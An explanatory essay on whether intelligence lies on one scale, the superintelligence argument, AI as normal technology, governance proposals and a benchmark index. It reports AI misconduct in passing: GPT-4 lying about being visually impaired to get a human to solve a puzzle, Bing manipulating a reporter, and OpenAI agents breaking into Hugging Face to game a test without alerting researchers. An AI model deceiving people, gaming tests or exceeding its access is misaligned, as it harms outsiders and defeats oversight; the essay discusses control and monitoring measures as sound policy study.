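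Müller revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in 2026, and its new section on superintelligence no longer includes this complaint. The section quotes Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that intelligence and final goals are separate axes, so almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. This wording puts intelligence on a single scale, but the thesis doesn't depend on that. Bostrom could just as well have said that almost any collection of abilities could serve almost any goal.

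The revised entry also mentions Müller and Michael Cannon's argument that the case that superintelligence threatens human extinction uses two notions of intelligence, one that includes moral thinking and one that doesn't. Defenders seem to need the broader notion to claim that a machine will surpass us at everything, and the narrower one to claim that it will never question a bad goal. If Müller and Cannon are right, the vertical axis stands for different things at different points in the argument. The entry notes that other philosophers support Bostrom's thesis.

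### Savant systems

Other critics start from the AI that companies have already built. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that anyone will ever build "strict AGI", her term for a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Her doubt goes against what she describes as the usual story, in which AI first matches a normal human mind and soon afterwards far surpasses it.

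Chatbots could already write a ten-page paper in seconds and draw on much of the internet to answer a question. They also made up facts, flattered their users and sometimes behaved erratically. In 2023, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Schneider calls such machines "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. Her list of deficits describes the chatbots of that time, but her argument would hold even if engineers fixed every fault, because the superhuman speed and recall would remain. Engineers would have to make the system worse to turn it into strict AGI, and they are unlikely to do that just to meet a definition.

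AI might go from worse than us in some ways to better than us in every way without ever resembling us. Schneider agrees with Bostrom that people may have only one chance to control a superintelligence. She worries that anyone who waits for a humanlike machine as a warning will miss what is happening.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept most of this but add that if intelligence had a single scale, any system that went from below us to above us would have to pass the human level at some point, though perhaps with a very odd mixture of strengths, just as hikers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. But they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

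### The human mark

The first of three complaints about "human-level intelligence" as a standard is that it shifts. People once considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect, but after computers mastered it, they decided that it hadn't required real intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly joked that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more.

The standard is also vague. To give a system one score for general intelligence, someone has to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, test the system on all of them and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a "Model X" that scores a system this way at 3.56. They say there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

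Finally, they call the human standard arguably unprincipled. Apes can't spell but presumably have general intelligence too, so AI could be measured against them instead. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic and mental arithmetic, so a test designed around human strengths will favour humans. We would do badly on a test designed around dolphins' strengths, because we can't communicate by echolocation. Our abilities also depend on our surroundings, since almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea.

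One objection is that psychologists have found a general factor in human mental ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the leading theory of human intelligence, which has a general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. If AI abilities also rose and fell together, we could learn a lot about an AI from one number.

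Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that *g* is at best a pattern within one species. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that doesn't make them human-level AI. A high score from a person suggests that the person can also do many things outside the test, because human minds have similar strengths and weaknesses. A machine with the same score may lack those other abilities. Researchers can measure whether AI models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, and the early evidence is mixed. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites an analysis by Krakauer in which one factor explained up to 92% of the differences between AI models until early 2024, but only about 64% once models specialised in reasoning appeared.

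### A small example with weights

Suppose we test a person and two AI systems on mathematics, manual skill and programming, each scored out of 100. System A is excellent at mathematics and programming but clumsy. System B is good at everything. The scores below are invented, and the last four columns combine them in different ways.

| | Mathematics | Manual skill | Programming | Average | Manual skill counts 60%, the others 20% each | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
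|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 61.7 |
| Person | 60 | 80 | 60 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| System B | 95 | 85 | 90 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

With equal weights, System A beats the person by 70 to 66.7. If manual skill counts for 60% of the total, the person wins by 72 to 58. When mathematics and programming share the remaining weight equally, the person leads once manual skill counts for more than about 38%. A software company might reasonably give manual skill less weight than that, and a hospital might reasonably give it more.

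Equal weights don't settle the ranking either, because there are several ways to take an average. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, and System A and the person tie exactly because both products are 288,000. The harmonic mean penalises low scores even more heavily, and the person wins. People who try to measure AGI face the same choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* plots each model's score as a curve, with an exponent that changes how the separate abilities combine. One model can therefore have many different scores even when the weights are fixed.

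System A and the person are like the two awkward suitcases. We can say who is better at mathematics and who has better hands, but who is more intelligent overall depends on how much weight we choose to give each ability, which the test results don't determine. Sometimes we can choose based on why we are measuring. For example, System A is better if we want to hire a programmer.

### What an exponential curve would need

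The rising curve has the same problem. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel noted, it needs a scale of intelligence on its vertical axis. A combined score would supply one, but the shape of the curve would then depend on how the score's components were weighted.

Suppose an AI system's score for one ability doubles each year, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, while its score for another stays at 40. If the growing ability gets 90% of the weight in a combined score, the system scores 13, 22, 40 and then 76, which looks explosive. If it gets 10%, the same system scores 37, 38, 40 and 44, which looks almost flat.

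Intelligence has no generally accepted zero or unit, but defenders of the singularity hypothesis often talk as though it had both. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad describes the view he is criticising as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and we can say that one stone weighs ten times as much as another because weight has a zero and a unit.

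Kelly asked many AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. They told him that they had no measure of it, and that progress didn't work that way. Kurzweil replied that AI improves level by level, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly took this to mean that the effort was growing exponentially while the results rose one step at a time. He was writing in 2017, and researchers have since begun to measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, so the experts' answer that they had no measure is now partly out of date.

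This objection is weaker against the best arguments for rapid change. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a 25-fold yearly increase in AI research labour by counting how many AI workers the world could run. Speed, cost and number of copies can all be measured in ordinary units, so an analyst can argue that research will accelerate sharply without claiming that anything called intelligence has doubled. The claim that each AI worker is also becoming a better thinker needs separate evidence.

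### Dominance

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a short post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. He wrote that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right on every point, because it "only needs to outperform us" and needn't be humanlike or unlimited.

Felten's example is the centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw and hit well. These are separate skills, but every centre fielder in the major leagues is better than Felten at all of them, and so is a better centre fielder. One system dominates another when it is at least as good on every ability and better on some. System B dominates the person in the table, leading by 35 points in mathematics, 5 in manual skill and 30 in programming. It therefore scores higher under any positive weights, and by at least 5 points if the weights add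 up to one. Dominance also doesn't depend on the units, so a different marking scheme for manual skill would change the size of the gap but leave System B ahead, as long as it kept the order.

"Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning when one mind dominates another, though it may be unclear in other cases, so Kelly is wrong to say it has none. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", requires something very close to dominance. It doesn't require ranking a squirrel against an octopus. Trade-offs don't rule out dominance. A professional fielder could probably run a little faster if he spent less time on batting practice, but he still outclasses Felten at both running and batting.

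One difficulty is that dominance becomes rare as the list of abilities grows. If two minds had unrelated scores on three abilities, one would score higher than the other on all three a quarter of the time. With twenty abilities, one would score higher on all of them about once in half a million cases. Correlated abilities make dominance much more likely, which is another reason it matters whether AI abilities rise together.

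Dominance also depends on how we divide up the abilities. Suppose that manual skill consists of precise work, at which System B scores 100 and the person 70, and catching things, at which System B scores 70 and the person 90. The averages are still 85 and 80, as in the table, but System B no longer dominates when the two skills are listed separately. A reader of Felten's post raised a similar doubt, writing that we know more or less which skills a centre fielder needs and asking whether we understand intelligence as well.

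Defenders of a single scale can allow for a few exceptions, and Bostrom's "virtually all" leaves room for them. In a decathlon, officials convert times and distances into points, and a different points table might change who wins the gold medal. But no sensible table would give it to a spectator who slightly beats the champion at one event. When almost every reasonable weighting gives the same result, a rough ranking is safe even though the weights are arbitrary. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) places bacteria, crows, children and language models in different regions of a many-dimensional space, and concludes that careful measurement becomes more necessary when intelligence has many dimensions.

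### The abilities that give control

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They link to a paper by the computer scientist Ernest Davis as an example of the criticism of a single scale, and they agree with its underlying point. They say that more computing power may not always produce a smarter machine, and that a smarter machine may not always be more powerful. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people can still do far more than chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between AI and us.

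Kelly's squirrel example supports their case. People don't surpass squirrels in every ability, because squirrels are better at remembering where the acorns are. Yet people decide whether the wood stays standing, because we have planning, language, tools and cooperation. So AI might not need to surpass us in every ability to escape our control. Surpassing us in the abilities that decide such a conflict could be enough.

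This also reduces the problem of arbitrary weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments that interest us. If we want to know whether people could stop a particular machine, the abilities that matter are the ones that would affect the outcome. We may not know what they are, but we can't choose them to suit ourselves. Such contests might still not rank machines on one scale, because one machine might defeat a second, which defeats a third, which defeats the first, as in rock, paper, scissors. But that doesn't matter if we are only asking whether people could stop one machine.

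The narrower claim needs more evidence than the drawing of a rising line. Its defenders have to say which abilities would give a machine control and show that AI is likely to acquire them. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show which abilities a machine would have to surpass ours in, or by how much.

### What people might keep

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that AI will never surpass people in every ability. They think it is likely to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and worse than us in others, sometimes within the same field. Its architecture differs from ours, and limits on data and training make it very unlikely that AI will reproduce every human ability. They write that people will probably keep some strengths as long as the architectures differ. They say AI is currently weak at reliably interpreting everyday scenes and using hands skilfully, for example.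 Schneider suggests that AI might always be worse than us at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel may be right that some human advantage will last, though it's hard to name one with confidence. Their own history of chess shows how badly people have judged which abilities are safely human. Companies also have a reason to work on whatever most limits their products. If clumsy hands keep robots out of warehouses, somebody will pay to improve the hands. Companies have most reason to improve the abilities customers want, so any remaining human strengths may have little commercial value.

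These strengths may or may not protect us. A machine that depended on people to repair its power supply would have a reason to keep them willing to help, and they could refuse. But a machine can sometimes get others to do what it can't. Schneider describes how GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a person to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out software, and told the person that it was visually impaired. And a very capable machine would be more dangerous if it lacked moral reasoning.

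A system with uneven abilities might also do great harm without being superintelligent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed to be good at hacking and coordination, but they didn't need to be better than people at everything. Schneider adds that AI services from different companies might combine into a larger system that nobody designed. Tests of a single system wouldn't reveal this danger, and the usual methods for giving one machine good goals might not work on the combined system.

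Strange mistakes can make AI systems look safer than they are. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, gets it wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. This finding weakens critics' claim that such errors prove the program understands nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and they still have general intelligence. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but its other abilities remain an open question. Ranking minds on one scale obscures this by placing the program far below us. Likewise, a brilliant result in mathematics doesn't show that a system can run a company.

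### What happens to the five premises

The criticism shows that minds do not all fall on one line. Squirrels are already hard to place on it, and AI systems with uneven abilities are harder. Minds still form a partial order, in which some are clearly more capable than others, but in many pairs neither is more capable overall.

The premise that people are not near the top of the scale still holds if we apply it to one ability at a time. There is obviously room above us in arithmetic and memory. Kelly asks why we shouldn't already be at or near the maximum, but he also thinks that each kind of thinking has its own limit. MIRI's argument about the birth canal is a reason to think that many of those limits are above the human level. Nobody knows how much room there is above us in abilities such as judging character.

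If minds can't be ranked on one scale, the premise that AI will pass us loses some of its support. On a single scale, a machine that starts below us and keeps improving will eventually pass us unless it hits a ceiling. But if intelligence consists of many abilities, a machine could keep improving at mathematics forever and never become good with its hands. Defenders of the premise therefore need evidence about each ability that matters. They can drop the claim that AI will surpass us at everything and still argue that it will surpass us at research, hacking and strategy, which may be enough to justify the worry about control.

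If machines pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, as Felten expects, the premise that the passage will be short becomes harder to test. If the passage began with the first mental task at which machines beat people, it began long ago with calculating machines, but if it begins when AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, it could last only months. Anyone who offers a date should therefore say which abilities it refers to. Gradual progress in separate abilities can also have sudden effects. An AI that can design and run experiments but can't tell when its results are wrong needs a human supervisor. If it gained that skill, a company could run thousands of copies with almost no supervision.

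The criticism does not affect the premise that late rules cannot restore control, because that premise concerns what people could do about a machine that had already escaped them. But it does affect how legislators should write early rules. A law against systems "more intelligent than people" would leave a court to decide how much each ability counts, and a company's lawyers could always find something that people still do better. A law that named particular abilities, such as breaking into secure networks without human help, would give inspectors something to test.

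## The case that AI will change society slowly enough for rules to follow

Even a law that names particular abilities takes years to pass. Some critics of the superintelligence argument think we have those years, because AI changes society only as fast as people put it to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

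### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. In adoption, people and organisations start using the products, which may require new habits, new job descriptions and new laws. A breakthrough can come suddenly, but most of its effects come only after it has been turned into products and people have adopted them.

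People who expect AI to change society slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

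Safety slows adoption further. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which inflated its test results. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as which defendants will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned from its own experience in hours. Self-driving cars learned in a similar way but took more than twenty years, because they can't crash over and over to learn from their mistakes.

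Figures on how many people use AI can give an exaggerated impression of how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects other parts of the case, agreed in 2026 that AI's effect on jobs had so far been ordinary. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, who had once seemed easy to replace.

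*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't operate without supervision. If that is why adoption has been slow, it could speed up once AI no longer needs supervision. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Electricity is good evidence of how quickly machines spread when people have to reorganise their work around them, but it is weaker evidence if the machines could do the reorganising themselves.

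### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much power AI has, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, rather than how intelligent it is. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. They gained that power through knowledge and tools, which now include AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

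Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. AI becomes capable enough to gain great power, and then it uses that power against us. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen and try to give the AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor try to prevent the first step, so that even a capable system with bad goals can't do much. Their methods include audits, continuous monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the security rule that nobody gets more access than the job requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would start approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win.

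They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If either prediction failed, it would count against their view. Persuading somebody to give £20 to charity wouldn't refute the second prediction, since people often do that anyway.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin may have been the most intelligent person in history. Physicists don't run the world. The people who do mostly have authority, and others trust them enough to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel expects automated companies to win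 through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI outwitting everyone. A reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI with the same goals could cooperate without anybody granting them authority. Trevithick could not copy himself, so his example is a poor guide to what such a group could do.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) raises a related doubt about Bostrom's book. He observes that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be to us as we are to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no dominion over mice. He adds that a faster machine only saves time, because a slower one could eventually do the same work.

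MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that saving time is the danger, and that the gap between a person and a machine thinking a million times faster would be far wider than the gap between elephants and mice. It grants that slow physical work could still hold the machine back, which would make it easier for people to monitor. Davis is right that a better mind doesn't automatically bring power. That gives us a reason to control access to laboratories, money and networks, but it doesn't show that access will stay under control.

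### Limiting what a system can control and know

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, turns this distinction into a policy. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives each AI system three scores between 0 and 1. Intelligence (I) is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test, knowledge (K) is usable information, and control (C) covers the actions the system can carry out. The system's practical competence is then

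IKC + KC + C.

A system with no control scores zero, however intelligent it is. A system with full knowledge and half of the possible control scores 1 with no intelligence and 1.5 with maximum intelligence. Giving it full control raises its score to 2 even with no intelligence. Luuk designed the formula so that control matters most. He calls it schematic and supports it with historical examples, not measurements. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and observations. Autocrats of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled a state.

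Luuk also ran a simulation in which an agent searches for useful discoveries among many hypotheses. With probability *b* it picks the best one available, and otherwise it guesses at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. Luuk sets *b* at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent. When a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligence has a 91% chance of picking one and the ordinary agent has a 19% chance, so the superintelligence makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. The ratio rises as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it can't go above nine.

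Every agent needs the same time to run a test. An agent that always chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time in software, but needed 902 in a physical version where each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk then added compulsory approvals at some steps. In software, these cut the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the superintelligence spent so little time on bad ideas that waiting for approval took up a much larger share of its total time than of the ordinary agent's.

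The limit of nine depends on scoring the ordinary agent at 0.1; a score of 0.001 would make it 900. In the model, a cleverer scientist also can't find a quicker test. Luuk says that it is not an empirical model of real AI systems and that it leaves out races between competitors. But it does show why intelligence can't remove a delay that really is fixed.

Luuk advises requiring two or more people, or a physical key, for critical actions, and keeping dangerous information out of a system's training data and search tools. He calls this putting "physics in the loop". He prefers it to limiting intelligence because, in a fast take-off, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than it improved itself. In a slow take-off, limits on control and knowledge would have time to work. But a ban like the one Congress is considering would apply before any such system was running, so this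 argument doesn't count against it. His other objection, that a developer outside the ban could still build the machine, does.

### Resilience in place of prevention

Governments can analyse the risks of a new technology in advance, restrict it as a precaution, make somebody pay for any damage afterwards, or help society withstand the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor take this list from the scholars Marchant and Stevens and favour the last approach, resilience.

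They think prevention fails because a request usually doesn't show how people will use the model's work. A persuasive email, for example, may be for marketing or for fraud. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people from fraudulent emails whether a model or a person wrote them. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies would create new weaknesses, because one flaw in a widely used model would affect everything built on it.

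Thompson found this unconvincing and thought that AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability and on how well society prepares, rather than on slow adoption.

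Narayanan and Kapoor still reject strict controls. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public. They say models that anybody can download are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would delay access by months at most. They add that programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years and are free to download, and that defenders use them to find and repair flaws in their own systems. But on the early internet, fifteen-year-olds brought down major shopping sites before defences improved. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the arrival of AI to go smoothly by default, and they worry about schools, hospitals and power grids.

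The few months' delay from restrictions would be more useful if defenders spent the time repairing hospital computers. Restrictions and resilience can therefore work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a short delay might help. They object to relying on restrictions as the main defence, which would need ever harsher enforcement as AI became cheaper to build.

Slow adoption would give governments time to prepare, but resilience also depends on whether they use it. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to help local hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this and has done little so far. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to work on such problems, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They wrote that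 institutions need serious reform and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

### The law that already exists

Much of the law needed to govern AI is already in force. A hospital has to meet the same standard of care whether a doctor or a program misreads a scan. Regulators can recall a dangerous machine whatever software runs it, and most countries make it a crime to break into someone else's computer by any method. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most high-risk industries are heavily regulated in ways that apply with or without AI. They want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, not on how companies develop it. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument isn't directed against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

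Finance is the best example of how existing law can handle machines that act on their own. The National Law Review explains that brokerage firms must name the people who supervise their automated systems, and that a firm can't escape liability for a faulty trading algorithm by blaming the software. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

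The self-driving car industry also suggests that safety and commercial success can go together. Waymo was careful and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out worse. Existing law works best when a harm is visible and has an obvious cause. People can usually find out why a car hit somebody, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act.

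The law can also leave gaps when a machine does something nobody intended. Computer-misuse laws generally punish people who meant to break in. If a company's AI agents broke into a rival's network and nobody at the company had intended it, prosecutors might struggle to find anyone guilty, though the victim could still sue. Regulators may not even hear about the break-in. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that US state laws may be badly suited to incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that the European duty to report them also has important limits.

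These laws would be almost useless against a system that nobody can stop, because they work by giving people and companies reasons to behave well. A company fears a lawsuit because it expects to exist when the case comes to court, and it can't pay out more than it owns. Existing law can still make such a system less likely by making companies careful beforehand.

### Inside the laboratory

The strongest objection to this case is that an AI system can be dangerous before society adopts it. A company can use a new model in its own laboratory on the day it finishes training, before any hospital buys it or any office reorganises around it. If the model can break into other computers or improve its successor, the decades that electricity took to change factories are irrelevant.

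Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system with dangerous habits would fail in unimportant tasks long before anybody trusted it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, they said, the owner would shut it down and redesign it. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. According to the National Law Review, the agents were trying to pass a test they expected to fail, none of them alerted a researcher, and OpenAI didn't notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The fault appeared during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor had expected, but the test harmed outsiders.

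One reply is that the results of faster laboratory work would still have to go through the slow stages of innovation and adoption before they changed the world. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. This is a reasonable forecast about jobs and economic growth, but it doesn't cover attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that human attackers don't have to wait for adoption. The same is true of a machine that attacks on its own initiative.

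A better reply relies on resilience, because well-defended targets are safer no matter who attacks them or where the attack starts. In July, a target noticed an attack that the developer had missed, but only after the attack had partly succeeded.

Luuk's measures could also apply inside the laboratory. Engineers can isolate the agents, give them only the access they need, and require a physical key for critical actions. Luuk grants that this protection is weakest where everything happens in software, because an agent can test thousands of ideas quickly and might get past the safeguards before anyone responds. Most AI research happens in software. If every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find in time, he says, controls would be futile and only good goals would help. He doubts that every system has such a flaw.

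The reply that best fits the law is to treat a laboratory's use of its own models like any other use. A company that lets a model write its successor is using that model for something important, even if it never sells it. The National Law Review suggests requiring documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build a successor, and making one senior person answerable for that approval. This would close much of the gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it would also make the view somewhat less reassuring, because rules for the laboratory have to be in force before the dangerous model is running there, while rules for hospitals and offices can develop as adoption spreads.

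### The disapproval of admirable dead people

If outside controls fail, much depends on the values developers have built into the machine. Davis thinks building them in is easier than Bostrom supposes. He would choose a group of admirable people who have died, let the machine read their biographies, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." They have to be dead because a machine could manipulate living people into changing their minds.

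Davis means this as a minimum standard, not a complete ethics. He thinks it resembles one of the ways people learn right from wrong, and that a machine following it wouldn't exterminate or enslave us. He also thinks a machine that could manipulate people would have to understand their morality, and that getting it to follow that morality wouldn't be very difficult technically. He would rather trust a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than one that worked out a better morality for itself.

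MIRI replies that a machine can understand a morality without adopting it, just as we can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It adds that if programmers install the guideline before the machine is intelligent, they have to define the dead people's preferences in code. If they wait and ask the intelligent machine to work out those preferences, they need some other reason to trust its answer.

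Developers can now give language models such an instruction in plain English, which weakens the point about code. The point about adopting a morality has become stronger because, according to the National Law Review, the agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated even though they knew they shouldn't.

The guideline has other faults. Many people admired in 1700 had no serious objection to slavery, so the choice of people matters a great deal. The dead also never considered some of the things a superintelligence might do, so the machine would have to guess what they would have thought. Still, a machine that obeyed the guideline would probably refuse to kill everybody, which was all Davis claimed for it.

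He also wanted every robot to contain an off switch that it couldn't reach. That is easier with one robot than with a program that may have copied itself to other computers. He also had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. In 2014 he thought such rules wouldn't affect any actual research for the foreseeable future.

### Too early or too late

The Collingridge dilemma is about when to make rules for a technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early car makers didn't think safety was their responsibility, and that changed only after decades of deaths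 and new standards.

People who expect slow change tend to stress how little early rule-makers know. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a law might label all of insurance "high-risk", although insurers use AI for tasks as different as deciding claims and reading scanned forms. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. Congress later passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also tried to restrict encryption, the technology that later made online banking possible. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer, whose position *Radical Optionality* summarises, would mostly limit government to enforcing existing law and encouraging voluntary standards.

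People who fear superintelligence stress the danger of waiting. In Collingridge's dilemma, late rules are hard to impose but still possible, as they were with cars, whereas they may be impossible if AI escapes human control. That would justify acting on much weaker evidence than governments usually want. But ignorance is also a bigger problem with superintelligence than it was with cars, because nobody has seen one and a rule might guard against the wrong danger.

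Both sides can also use the other half of the dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that strict early controls would entrench a few large companies. Their opponents can answer that freely releasing a powerful model is just as hard to undo, since nobody can recall every copy.

Collingridge recommended choices that people can correct later. LawAI takes a similar approach to AI. It assumes that an AI transition as large as the industrial revolution could begin within ten years, but that nobody knows what form it will take, so it wants governments to build up their ability to respond before they know which rules they will need. Narayanan and Kapoor support several measures of this kind, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government. They also want officials to be ready to change course if AI stops developing like a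 normal technology, which officials can do only if they have a way to detect the change.

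## Can AI ability be measured with one number?

Officials who want to know whether AI is still developing like a normal technology need a way to measure its progress. The usual one is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to each model and mark in the same way. Within a year or two the best models get almost everything right, so researchers write a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is probably the closest thing we have to a real vertical axis for Bostrom's drawing, although Epoch AI puts only machines on it.

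### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

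where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half marks.

WinoGrande, for example, tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Ho and colleagues fix its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, to give the other estimates a reference point. They estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should get about 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would get about 6% and GPT-5 about 61%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on the easy test and 55 on the hard one, so a plain average of raw scores would depend heavily on which tests it included.

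Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper's data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method works because models that have taken several tests connect those that haven't taken the same ones. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken another, B links A and C. Chess ratings use much the same method to compare players who have never met.

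The formula assumes that each model has a single ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they assumed it for simplicity. The formula still predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

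To account for such differences, Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking. A model with a general score of 155 can have a mathematics score of 160, meaning it does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

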